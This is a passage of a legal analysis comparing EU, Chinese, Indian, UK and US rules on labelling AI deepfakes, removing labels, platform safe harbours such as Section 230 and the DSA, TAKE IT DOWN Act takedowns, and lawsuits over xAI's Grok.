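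The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026, explain who counts as a deployer, but they do not bind the courts. On the Commission's reading, a deployer takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. An advertising agency that generates a celebrity's likeness is a deployer, but its individual designers are not. A client that orders the advertisement and leaves the use of AI to the agency is not a deployer either.

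Paragraph 16 excludes platforms, broadcasters and others who only pass on third-party content. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve labels and provenance signals, but the AI Act does not penalise them for failing to. Under paragraph 17, a broadcaster that shows a private person's deepfake does not become a deployer by labelling it, though media law may separately require a label. Ben, Chloe and Dev did not use the AI tool that made the video, so Article 50 does not require them to label it.

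Ana used the tool, but paragraph 19 exempts people who act in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from such videos is acting professionally and must label them. A volunteer who makes a deepfake on behalf of a political party may also fall outside the exemption, because the party's own duty covers people acting for it.

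The size of the audience does not affect this exemption, though it does affect the GDPR's exemption for household activities. Ana could therefore post an unlabelled deepfake to a million people without breaching Article 50, even though the same post would bring her under data protection law. The company that provides her tool must still add provenance signals to the file.

### A deepfake without an intention to deceive

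Under the AI Act, content is a deepfake if it looks or sounds like an existing person, thing, place or event and somebody could mistake it for the truth, whether or not the deployer intends to deceive anyone. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic invented person can count. Its examples of deepfakes include a synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) points out that a synthetic voiceover may need a label even if everyone involved has agreed to it.

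Whether synthetic media counts as a deepfake can depend more on its context than on its realism. Cinema audiences do not expect the background of an adventure film to be authentic, so an AI-generated prairie behind real actors is not a deepfake, but a digital replica of a dead actor can be. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work, such as in the credits.

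Deployers must consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, including children and older people who may be easier to mislead. They need not anticipate every later copy, so a company that shows a video only to its subscribers does not have to assume that the general public will see it. Reed Smith observes that the argument for disregarding later copies is weaker for content designed for people to copy and repost.

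Under Article 50, a deployer must inform everyone exposed to a deepfake, including people who see it long after the first viewer. A deployer working with distributors should therefore take proportionate steps, such as contract terms, to keep the label visible. Only the deployer owes this duty, so a stranger who downloads and reposts the video does not take it on.

### Dates, fines and fault

The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with one exception. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add detectable provenance signals, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label under Article 50, even if someone spreads them later.

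National authorities enforce most of these rules, and the EU's AI Office supervises some providers. Providers and deployers can both be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is lower.

Article 50 does not require proof that a deployer knew its content was a deepfake. The guidelines list negligence and intention among the factors that authorities should weigh when deciding whether to fine a deployer and how much, but they may understate the role of fault. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar list in the GDPR and held that authorities may fine only intentional or negligent infringements. If the Court reads the AI Act the same way, a broadcaster whose staff could not have discovered that their editing software had generated a scene would escape a fine, though the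 authority could still order it to add a label.

### China's declarations and graded checks

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, also apply to people who publish synthetic media non-commercially. Users who publish such content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. This duty also covers content made by someone else. Uploading another person's video appears to count as publishing it, though the Measures do not specify whether pressing a repost button does.

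Platforms must also check what users upload, and the warning they add depends on what they find:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the content as synthetic | The content is synthetic |
| No such metadata, but a declaration by the user | The content may be synthetic |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected of being synthetic |

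In each case, the platform must write information about itself and the content into the file's metadata. The next platform can then check that metadata even if the original tool left no signal. This helps only if the metadata stays in the file as it moves between platforms.

A tool's provider may give a user an unlabelled file on request. The provider must first make the user's labelling duties clear in the service agreement, and must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. If the user publishes the file without declaring that it is synthetic, investigators may be able to trace it to an account.

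Article 10 of the Measures forbids any organisation or individual to "maliciously" delete, alter, fabricate or conceal a label, or to supply tools or services for doing so. The Measures do not define malice. Cropping out a label to make viewers believe a false confession is clearly malicious, but cropping one out while trimming a picture to fit a frame probably is not.

No comparable word qualifies the duty to declare. Read literally, the duty would apply to Dev if he uploaded his own copy of the video, even though he cannot declare what he does not know. The Measures leave penalties to other laws, and China's Administrative Penalty Law generally bars a penalty if the person proves that he was not at fault. Dev would have to explain why he believed the video was real.

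### India's duties on platforms

Amendments to India's Information Technology Rules took effect on 20 February 2026. According to *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, the rules cover synthetic pictures, video and sound that look or sound real and portray a person or event as if genuine. Platforms and AI services must give such content, if lawful, a prominent label and, where technically feasible, a permanent provenance signal. They must not enable anyone to remove or suppress either.

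Large social media platforms must ask every uploader whether the content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer before publishing the content. Dev can honestly answer "no", but Ben would be lying if he did. If a platform "knowingly" permits unlabelled synthetic content, it fails its duty of due diligence and puts its immunity at risk. Nishith Desai Associates criticise the rules for leaving the threshold of knowledge unclear. A cautious platform might label too much, and users would learn to ignore the labels.

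A label does not make content lawful if the rules prohibit it, as they do non-consensual intimate images and deceptive depictions of real people or events. The sexual video is unlawful with or without Ana's label. Ben's copies of the other two videos are probably also unlawful, because without the label they deceive viewers.

The labelling duties fall on companies, but users can still face consequences. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a guide on an Indian government portal, says that platforms must act against users who share unlawful synthetic content as well as those who create it. Platforms may delete the post, suspend the account and, where the law requires, disclose the user's identity to the complainant or the authorities. The guide does not mention any requirement that users know the content is synthetic,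 so Dev could have his account suspended for sharing something he believed was real.

In April 2026 the ministry proposed that labels should stay visible for the whole duration of the content, according to Rediff's *AI-Generated Content* (2026). Such a rule would stop people from removing a label by trimming the opening seconds, but it would not prevent Ben from cropping a mark out of the corner of every frame.

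### California's provenance rules and New York's advertising law

California's AI Transparency Act has applied to generative AI tools with more than a million monthly users since 2 August 2026. The companies behind them must embed provenance signals, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. An amending statute, AB 853, adds duties from 1 January 2027 for social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users.

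From that date, large platforms will have to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data and let users inspect it. They must also not "knowingly strip" such data, so far as keeping it is technically feasible. A platform might argue that its compression software removes metadata automatically and that no employee decides to remove it from any particular file. That argument should fail if the company knows how its software treats every upload. Platforms would find it harder to claim ignorance after the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which most original signals disappeared from downloaded copies. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

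Neither California statute requires individual users to preserve a label. Ben can therefore crop the video, and anyone can take a screenshot, without breaching either statute.

New York's law on synthetic performers, in force since 9 June 2026, covers only advertisements. Anyone who produces or creates an advertisement for a commercial purpose must conspicuously disclose that it contains a synthetic performer if they have "actual knowledge" of this. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. An advertiser whose agency secretly used a synthetic model would not be liable. Under the EU rules, the agency, as the deployer, would probably have to label the advertisement, whether or not anyone could prove what it knew.

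The knowledge test suits advertising because somebody involved in the production usually knows whether the performer is synthetic. It may also benefit advertisers who do not ask, unless courts treat wilful blindness as actual knowledge. The law does not help the people in Ana's videos, because it defines a synthetic performer as one that viewers would not recognise as any identifiable real performer.

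| Regime | Who must label or mark | Duty on a later sharer | Mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers and professional deployers | None | None stated, but a fine may require negligence |
| China | AI services, platforms and users who publish | Probably, if he uploads a copy | None stated for declaring; malice for removing a label |
| India | AI services and platforms | A declaration when uploading to a large platform | Knowledge, for large platforms that permit unlabelled content |
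| California | Large AI tools; large platforms from 2027 | None | Knowledge, for platforms that strip signals |
| New York | People who produce advertisements | None | Actual knowledge |

### How copyright law treats removed information

American copyright law offers a model for a rule against removing labels. Section 1202 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 1998, protects "copyright management information", such as a photographer's name or the terms for using a picture. A person who removes it without permission is liable only if two mental-state requirements are met:

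1. He removed or altered the information intentionally.
2. He knew that this would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal a copyright infringement. In a civil case, it is enough that he had reasonable grounds to know.

The section also covers people who distribute a work after somebody else has removed the information. They are liable only if they know it was removed without permission and also meet the second requirement. Civil damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. A criminal conviction also requires that the person acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

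In *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020), a deliberate removal met the test. A BuzzFeed journalist copied a news photograph and replaced the photographer's credit with the name of a law firm. The company argued that it was liable only if he knew the false credit would lead other people to infringe. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed and held that it was enough for him to know that the change would conceal BuzzFeed's own infringement. The photographer received $5,000 for the missing credit and $3,750 for the copying.

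*Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), a case about automatic removal, had the opposite result. Two photographers took pictures of houses for estate agents, who uploaded them through CoreLogic's software. The software resized the pictures and dropped their metadata. The photographers argued that missing metadata makes infringement easier to hide. The federal appeals court in California held that the photographers needed evidence, such as a past pattern of infringement, that CoreLogic knew or had reason to know the probable effect of its software, and that a general possibility was not enough.

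Section 1202 will rarely apply to AI labels. The words "AI-generated" do not identify an author or an owner, and US law gives no copyright to a video that a machine produced without human authorship. But a legislature could adapt the section by replacing infringement with deception. A person would then be liable for intentionally removing a label while knowing that the removal would lead viewers to take synthetic content for authentic. For civil claims, reasonable grounds to know would suffice.

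The COPIED Act, a bill that US senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, takes a similar approach. It would forbid anyone from knowingly removing provenance information to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. Ben posted the video for no commercial purpose, so the bill would probably not apply to him.

### Ben's cropping and an app's cropping

Suppose another sharer, Eli, receives Ana's labelled copy and posts it through an app that converts videos to a vertical format. The conversion cuts off the corner with the label and discards the metadata, and Eli never notices.

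| Rule | Ben removes the label on purpose | Eli's app removes it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No breach | No breach by Eli |
| China | Breach | No malicious removal, but Eli should have declared the content if he knew it was synthetic |
| India | No separate penalty for the removal, but he may lose his account | The app's operator may be in breach |
| California | No breach | No breach by Eli; from 2027, a large platform may be in breach if it knowingly stripped the metadata |
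| New York | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| A rule modelled on section 1202 | Liable | Eli is not liable unless he learns of the removal |

Eli's position changes if he sees that his post has lost its label and then sends that version to another group. He still did not remove the label, but he is knowingly distributing a copy without it. Under a rule modelled on section 1202, he could be liable if he also knew that the group would believe the video. He could avoid liability by writing "AI-generated" above the video.

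Chloe suspected that the video was fake, but she would not be liable under such a rule for reposting Ben's copy because she did not know that it had ever carried a label. Dev would not be liable either, since he did not even suspect that the video was fake.

A sharer may also remove a label deliberately without wanting to deceive anyone, for example because it covers the subtitles. He meets the first requirement, but whether he meets the second for a civil claim depends on where he posts the video. It would not mislead members of a forum for AI art, but it might mislead readers of a local news group.

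### The gap in the EU rules

A deepfake in the EU can lose its label without anyone in the chain breaching Article 50. The toolmaker adds its signals, Ana is exempt, and Ben, Chloe and Dev are not deployers. Article 35 of the Digital Services Act lists prominent markings among the measures that the largest platforms may use to reduce systemic risks. This duty covers risk across a whole service and does not require a label on every deepfake. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) considers who would be liable if somebody removed the markings from a well-marked deepfake and spread it, and finds no clear answer in the rules.

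The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) fills only part of the gap. It is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to Reed Smith. AI companies that sign must prohibit, in their terms of use or documentation, the intentional removal of metadata, except for good-faith processing such as security audits and research. For open-source systems, they need only alert users that leaving metadata in place is best practice. Signatories must not offer tools whose purpose is to defeat machine-readable signals. The code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata.

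None of this applies to Ben. He cropped a visible label, while the required prohibition concerns metadata. He also never used the tool, so he probably never agreed to its terms. If he had painted over the label with an AI eraser, one could argue that he had used an AI system to manipulate a deepfake and had therefore become a deployer. The personal exemption would still protect him unless he ran his account as a business.

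Supporters of a ban on deliberate removal can point out that one person can deprive many others of a warning, as Ben did when he cropped out the label that Ana's viewers had seen and posted the file. People also tend to trust unlabelled pictures more when they see labels on others, so a remover can gain more as companies label more of their output. Removal would be comparatively simple to prove. The labelled file that Ben received and the cropped file that he posted would be good evidence of it, although a prosecutor would still have to show that he made the change himself and knew its likely effect.

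A ban on removing labels would not catch people who avoid labels from the start. Someone who runs an open-source generator on his own computer may get a file with no label or signal to remove. Determined deceivers would switch to such tools, so the ban would mostly catch casual users of mainstream services. This is a serious limit, but the ban could still be useful because casual users like Ben also spread harmful videos.

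Some removals are legitimate. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta had put a "Made with AI" label on real photographs after minor edits, and a photographer should be free to remove an incorrect label. Metadata can also expose a person who shares evidence of abuse. California's statute addresses this privacy problem by protecting only provenance data that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user. A ban would not apply to either person if it covered only people who knew the removal would mislead viewers about synthetic content.

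Article 50 is also a poor place for such a ban. Authorities that supervise products are not equipped to investigate millions of private accounts, and fines designed for companies would be far too high for most individuals. National criminal or civil law would be a better place for it, and the Commission's guidelines leave other national laws on harmful content in place. A country could begin with civil liability for deliberate removal and reserve criminal penalties for people who remove a label knowing that viewers will be deceived about a real person or a public danger.

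A duty on every sharer to label synthetic media would be much harder to justify. Dev could comply only by running a detection tool on each video he shares, and a clean result would not prove the video was real. Ana's exemption is easier to question, because she knows her video is synthetic and could label it with almost no effort. Her privacy is a good reason not to regulate a face swap she sends to her sister, but a weak reason not to regulate a realistic confession she posts to strangers two days before an election.

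## When platforms and reposting users are shielded

The woman in the sexual video may never learn who Ben is, but she can find the platform, and the platform can delete every copy on its service. Safe harbours determine whether she can force it to delete them and whether she can sue if it refuses. The American safe harbour also protects many people who repost, so some of the civil claims described above would fail.

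### How Section 230 works

The U.S. Congress enacted *47 USCS § 230*, usually called Section 230, in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. The year before, a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated them. That gave services a reason to stop moderating. Under Section 230, courts may not treat any "provider or user" of an online service as the publisher or speaker of somebody else's information. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* sets out three conditions for this protection:

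1. The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", a term that covers practically every website and app.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the content.
3. Another "information content provider" supplied the content.

The *2017 US Code* defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. A separate rule protects services that remove material in good faith, so Ben would struggle to sue the platform for deleting his post.

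The leading case on notice is *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). In 1995, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Angry callers threatened him for weeks. AOL removed the first advertisement, but more appeared, and Zeran sued AOL for reacting too slowly. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim even though he had told AOL about the posts. It reasoned that if every complaint could create liability, the safest course for a service would be to delete whatever anyone complained about. A candidate who sends the platform a detailed fact-check therefore has no libel claim against it if the election video stays up. In England, *Godfrey v Demon Internet* had the opposite result.

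### People who repost

Ilena Rosenthal, a women's health activist, received an article by email that accused a doctor of stalking a Canadian radio producer, and she posted a copy to two newsgroups, according to the California Supreme Court's opinion in *Barrett v. Rosenthal*. A lower appeals court would have let the doctor sue her as a distributor who knew or should have known that the article was false, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2006. Goldman (2006) explains in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* that the Supreme Court read "user" to mean anyone connected online and held that Section 230 bars liability as a distributor as well as a publisher. The judges acknowledged that the result was troubling but left it to Congress to change.

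The New Hampshire Supreme Court applied the same rule to retweets in *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022). A student had altered a school website to suggest that a teacher wanted to seduce pupils, another had tweeted a picture of the altered page, and others had retweeted it. The court held that the retweeters were protected users.

Chloe and Dev can therefore defeat most American libel claims over the election video, even if they knew the accusation was false. The protection depends on who supplied the content, so it does not cover anything they write themselves. If Chloe adds "confirmed, he took the money", she can be liable for that caption.

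Ben's position is weaker because he changed the video. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes content unlawful. The court gave the example of an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork. Cropping "AI-generated" out of a fake confession has much the same effect. For the sexual video, Ben could argue that removing the label did not contribute to what made it unlawful, since a label never made up for the missing consent. That argument would fail if he had commissioned the video from Ana, because he would share responsibility for creating it.

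He might also lose protection because of how he got the file. Under *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), from the same appeals court, the defence covers material only if a reasonable person would think the sender provided it for publication online. If Ana made clear that the video was for Ben alone, he does not meet that test.

### Crimes and claims outside the shield

Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law. Its exception names section 223 of the Communications Act, where Congress placed the TAKE IT DOWN Act's offence, so federal prosecutors can charge Chloe over the sexual video. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs "Take It Down Act" Into Law* (2025) describes that offence as aimed at users who post rather than at platforms.

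Section 230 has no similar exception for state crimes, and it overrides inconsistent state law. Federal courts have relied on it to block state criminal statutes aimed at websites. A sharer facing the Minnesota or Texas offences could try the same defence, although courts have seldom had to apply it to individuals. The ruling against X in Minnesota does not settle whether users can rely on it.

Section 230's effect on federal civil claims is also uncertain. It has no general exception for them, so Chloe might invoke it against a section 6851 claim over the sexual video. A court could answer that Congress created that claim to be used against people who disclose intimate images, and that it would achieve little if it did not cover online sharing.

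The shield does not cover intellectual property claims, but appeals courts disagree on whether these include state rights in a person's likeness. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exception to federal rights. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, included state rights in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Whether the woman can win a claim against Dev under Tennessee's ELVIS Act could therefore depend on where she sues. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES bill would have avoided this dispute by classifying its new right as intellectual property.

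### When a platform recommends the video

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a dangerous "challenge" from videos that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The Third Circuit held that the recommendations are TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 does not protect it from claims based on them. The court drew on a recent Supreme Court decision that treated a platform's curation as speech under the First Amendment.

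The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), where the plaintiff argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church. The court treated sorting and ranking content as part of publishing.

If *Anderson* is right, a platform that pushes the election video into people's feeds cannot rely on Section 230 for the recommendation, though the candidate would still have to prove libel, including actual malice. The same reasoning could expose users who repost the video, because choosing to repost is at least as expressive as an algorithm's ranking. Extending *Anderson* to individuals would undermine *Barrett*, but the Third Circuit did not consider whether its reasoning applies to them.

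In *California v. Meta*, decided in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that defendants cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies them Section 230 protection. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) argues that services and individual users will have to pay for long lawsuits that Section 230 ultimately bars, and will delete more speech to avoid them. The concern is reasonable, especially for someone like Chloe, who has no legal department. But trial judges still dismiss many cases at the start. In September, one dismissed a proposed class action over scam apps in Google's store because of Section 230, though the plaintiffs may amend it (Law360, *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*).

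### The EU's conditional shield

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects a host until it has actual knowledge of illegal content. The host must then remove or block the content expeditiously to keep its protection. For damages claims, it is enough that the host was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent, even if it lacked actual knowledge. Article 8 forbids authorities from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what users store.

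Under Article 16, hosts must let anyone report illegal content electronically. A report gives the host actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A report from a woman who identifies herself in the sexual video and says she never consented would probably meet that standard. A candidate's bare denial of the confession would probably not, but a link to the original footage would help. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite legal scholars who think a breach of the AI Act's disclosure duty is unlikely to oblige platforms to remove a post, so a missing label is a poor ground for a report.

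The DSA also protects uploaders. Platforms must give reasons for a removal and, unless they are small, handle complaints about it. They must also temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU Court of Justice allowed national courts to order hosts to remove equivalent posts as well as identical ones, provided that the host does not have to make an independent assessment. A mirrored copy of the sexual video could fall within such an order.

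Article 6 does not protect Chloe or Dev, because it covers only services that store other people's information. European law can also hold users responsible for posts they did not write. In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the conviction of a local politician who had not removed other people's hateful comments from his public Facebook wall.

### Russmedia and data protection

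In 2018 somebody used a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The hosting rules require prompt removal on notice, and Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

The Court of Justice nevertheless ruled in *Russmedia* (2025) that the company could be liable under the GDPR. It held that the marketplace was jointly responsible, with the advertiser, for the personal data in the advertisement. Such an operator must do three things:

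- Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life.
- It must check whether the advertiser is the person shown and, if not, refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies.
- It must take security measures against the copying of such advertisements to other sites.

The Court held that the hosting exemption does not excuse breaches of these duties and did not regard the checks as general monitoring. The ruling interpreted the hosting rules that preceded the DSA, but the DSA also leaves the GDPR intact.

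It is unclear how far *Russmedia* extends to social networks. The Court relied partly on terms that let the company use and pass on advertisements for its own purposes, and many social networks have similar terms. But verifying everyone shown in every upload would be a far larger task for a network than reviewing advertisements is for a marketplace. If the ruling does apply to social networks, the woman in the sexual video could claim damages even if the platform deleted it within minutes of her report. The candidate would benefit less, because a false confession to fraud does not obviously reveal the kind of sensitive data at issue in *Russmedia*.

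### One report under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required American platforms to remove intimate images on request. This duty applies to services open to the public that primarily host user content, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It covers deepfakes because a digital forgery is a kind of "intimate visual depiction" under the Act.

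Suppose the woman finds Ben's post on Monday at 9 a.m. and opens the platform's reporting form. Her request must contain:

1. her signature, or that of someone authorised to act for her
2. enough information to locate the video
3. a brief statement of her good-faith belief that it is not consensual, with any relevant information
4. her contact details

She needs neither a court order nor proof that the video is fake. If her request is valid, the platform must remove the video as soon as possible, and by Wednesday at 9 a.m. at the latest. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". If Chloe used the share button, her repost will usually disappear with the original. If Dev downloaded the file and uploaded it again, the platform can look for his copy by comparing hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now in Full Effect*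 (Dupree, Hanlon and Laub, 2026) recommends that platforms consider this technology.

If the video is still up on Wednesday afternoon, she can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Dupree and colleagues. The Act does not let her sue the platform, and Section 230 would probably block a state claim for leaving the video up. The platform might argue that Section 230 also protects it from the FTC, but accepting that argument would defeat the purpose of the Act, which is later and more specific.

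On Thursday, somebody mirrors the video, adds music and uploads it. The platform's duty to look for copies covers only identical files, so the woman must send another request. The platform can use hashes that tolerate small changes, but the Act does not require this. If the platform uses them anyway, Section 230 protects it when it removes the copies in good faith.

If a candidate's aide falsely reports a genuine, fully clothed recording as an intimate image, the platform has no duty to remove it, but someone has to look at the recording to find that out. A platform can be penalized for mistakenly refusing a valid request, whereas the Act protects good-faith removal even if the material turns out to be lawful. That protection applies only when circumstances make unlawful publication "apparent", so it may not cover a platform that deletes all reported material without looking at it. Unlike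 American copyright law, the Act has no penalty for false requests and no procedure for restoring a post.

A broadcaster lawfully posts an explicit excerpt from a deepfake of a politician while reporting that her rival commissioned it. The removal duty lacks the criminal offence's exception for matters of public concern, so the platform must remove the post if the politician submits a valid request. The broadcaster could blur the intimate parts to avoid removal. It could also show the excerpt on its own website, because the Act excludes sites that consist mainly of content their operators select.

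### Over-removal and encryption

Miers calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship" and argues that in practice it creates a sweeping system for removing speech. The short deadline and one-sided penalties support that concern, because they give a small forum with one volunteer moderator little reason to defend a disputed post.

Supporters emphasise that delay harms victims. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), more than 120 organisations backed the bill, including victims' groups and police representatives. The law firm C.A. Goldberg, in *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*, welcomes the Act as "a long overdue win" but notes unanswered questions about its enforcement and effectiveness. The Act covers a much narrower category of content than a general ban on falsehoods would.

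Both sides have a point. Congress could address much of the criticism without slowing removal if it let uploaders contest a decision after the post comes down, penalised knowingly false removal requests and added an exception for news.

The Act exempts email and broadband providers but has no exception for encrypted messaging. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipients can read a message, so the provider cannot search messages for an image. Critics fear that providers would weaken encryption or scan messages on users' phones to avoid penalties.

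A private messaging service may not be a "forum" for user content, though the Act's reference to "messages" makes this uncertain. Even if it is one, the Act is unlikely to require it to break encryption. The request must contain enough information to locate the image, and the provider need only make "reasonable" efforts to find "known" copies. A recipient can also often forward an offending message to the provider, which then knows what it contains. An express exemption would remove the doubt.

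### Removal duties in the UK and India

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to have systems designed to take down illegal content swiftly once they learn of it. Ofcom, the regulator, examines those systems and does not rule on individual posts. In February 2026, the government announced that it would add a 48-hour limit for removing reported intimate images through the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

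British platforms must also consider the sharer's state of mind. Under section 192 of the 2023 Act, they must treat content as illegal if they have reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. In the false emergency, Ben's post could be illegal content if the evidence suggested that he knew the order was fake and meant to frighten people. Dev's identical post would not be, because he believed the warning he passed on. A platform could remove both posts under its own rules, but software that matches files cannot easily apply a legal test that depends on what each poster knew.

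India has much shorter deadlines. Its 2026 amendments give platforms two hours to act on an individual's complaint about an intimate image or about impersonation, including "artificially morphed images". The candidate could therefore complain about the election video, and the woman about hers. For other unlawful content, platforms have three hours after a court order or an authorised government notice. The two-hour deadline helps a victim before a video spreads, but it leaves platforms hardly any time to check whether a politician's complaint is honest.

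| Jurisdiction | What triggers removal | Deadline | Safeguard for the uploader | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, intimate images | A valid request from the person shown or a representative | 48 hours | None in the Act | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| EU | Actual knowledge of illegal content | Expeditiously | Reasons and, on most platforms, a complaints procedure | Loss of the shield; fines of up to 6% of turnover for breaching DSA duties |
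| UK | Awareness of illegal content | Swiftly; 48 hours announced for intimate images | Complaints procedure | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is greater |
| India | A complaint by the person shown, or an official order | 2 or 3 hours | Complaint to the platform, then a government-appointed committee | Loss of the shield |

### Actions against platforms

The FTC began enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act with letters warning a dozen websites to comply, Newsroom America reported on 20 May. The larger disputes concern Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload a photograph of a real person and have Grok digitally undress them in the image. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

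The European Commission is investigating X under the DSA's rules on systemic risk. Those rules apply even if X did not know about any particular image, so the hosting shield does not protect X in this investigation. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". In July, the Commission approved X's plan to comply with the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but the Grok investigation was still open on 3 December. That week, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions will help if regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

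Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that Ofcom opened its own investigation into X in January. In October, Ofcom said it still had concerns about how X handles illegal hate and terrorist content, despite improvements. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) links the January investigation to the Grok images, but the October warning concerned other material.

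Minnesota has gone further than the federal takedown duty by banning nudification tools. Its law took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 for each unlawful access or download. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) said the law applies regardless of the provider's state of mind and even if the person shown consents. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026), xAI calls the law an overbroad restriction on speech and calculates that 100,000 images could cost a business $50 billion.

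Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 4 September. xAI had sued only five days before the law took effect, and the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his view that a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had changed Grok in the state before the ruling. The constitutional challenge continues.

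Private lawsuits are testing whether Section 230 covers images generated by a platform's own software. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexual images of her generated by Grok, including some based on childhood photographs. She says she asked for the images to be removed without success, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). In her complaint, she calls Grok's output "xAI's own creation", The Verge reports, and xAI responded by suing her in Texas.

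A judge in California refused on 28 September to pause a separate proposed class action or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. X's terms direct users to sue in northern Texas, but the broadcaster KQED notes that one plaintiff is not alleged to be an X user. This procedural ruling does not decide whether Section 230 applies.

xAI's best argument is that users choose the photograph and write the request, so Grok is a neutral tool like a photo editor. But the user supplies a clothed person, and the software produces the naked body that makes the picture unlawful. Under the *Roommates.com* test, that looks like a material contribution. X would have a better defence if it merely hosted a picture that somebody had made with another company's tool.

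xAI has also tried to place responsibility on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first such case by an AI company, and notes that a claim in the London High Court tests whether xAI itself is answerable. A finding against the user would not clear xAI. Section 230 treats anyone who is partly responsible for creating content as its provider, so a court could find that both of them made the image and that neither is shielded.

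## What the enforcement record shows

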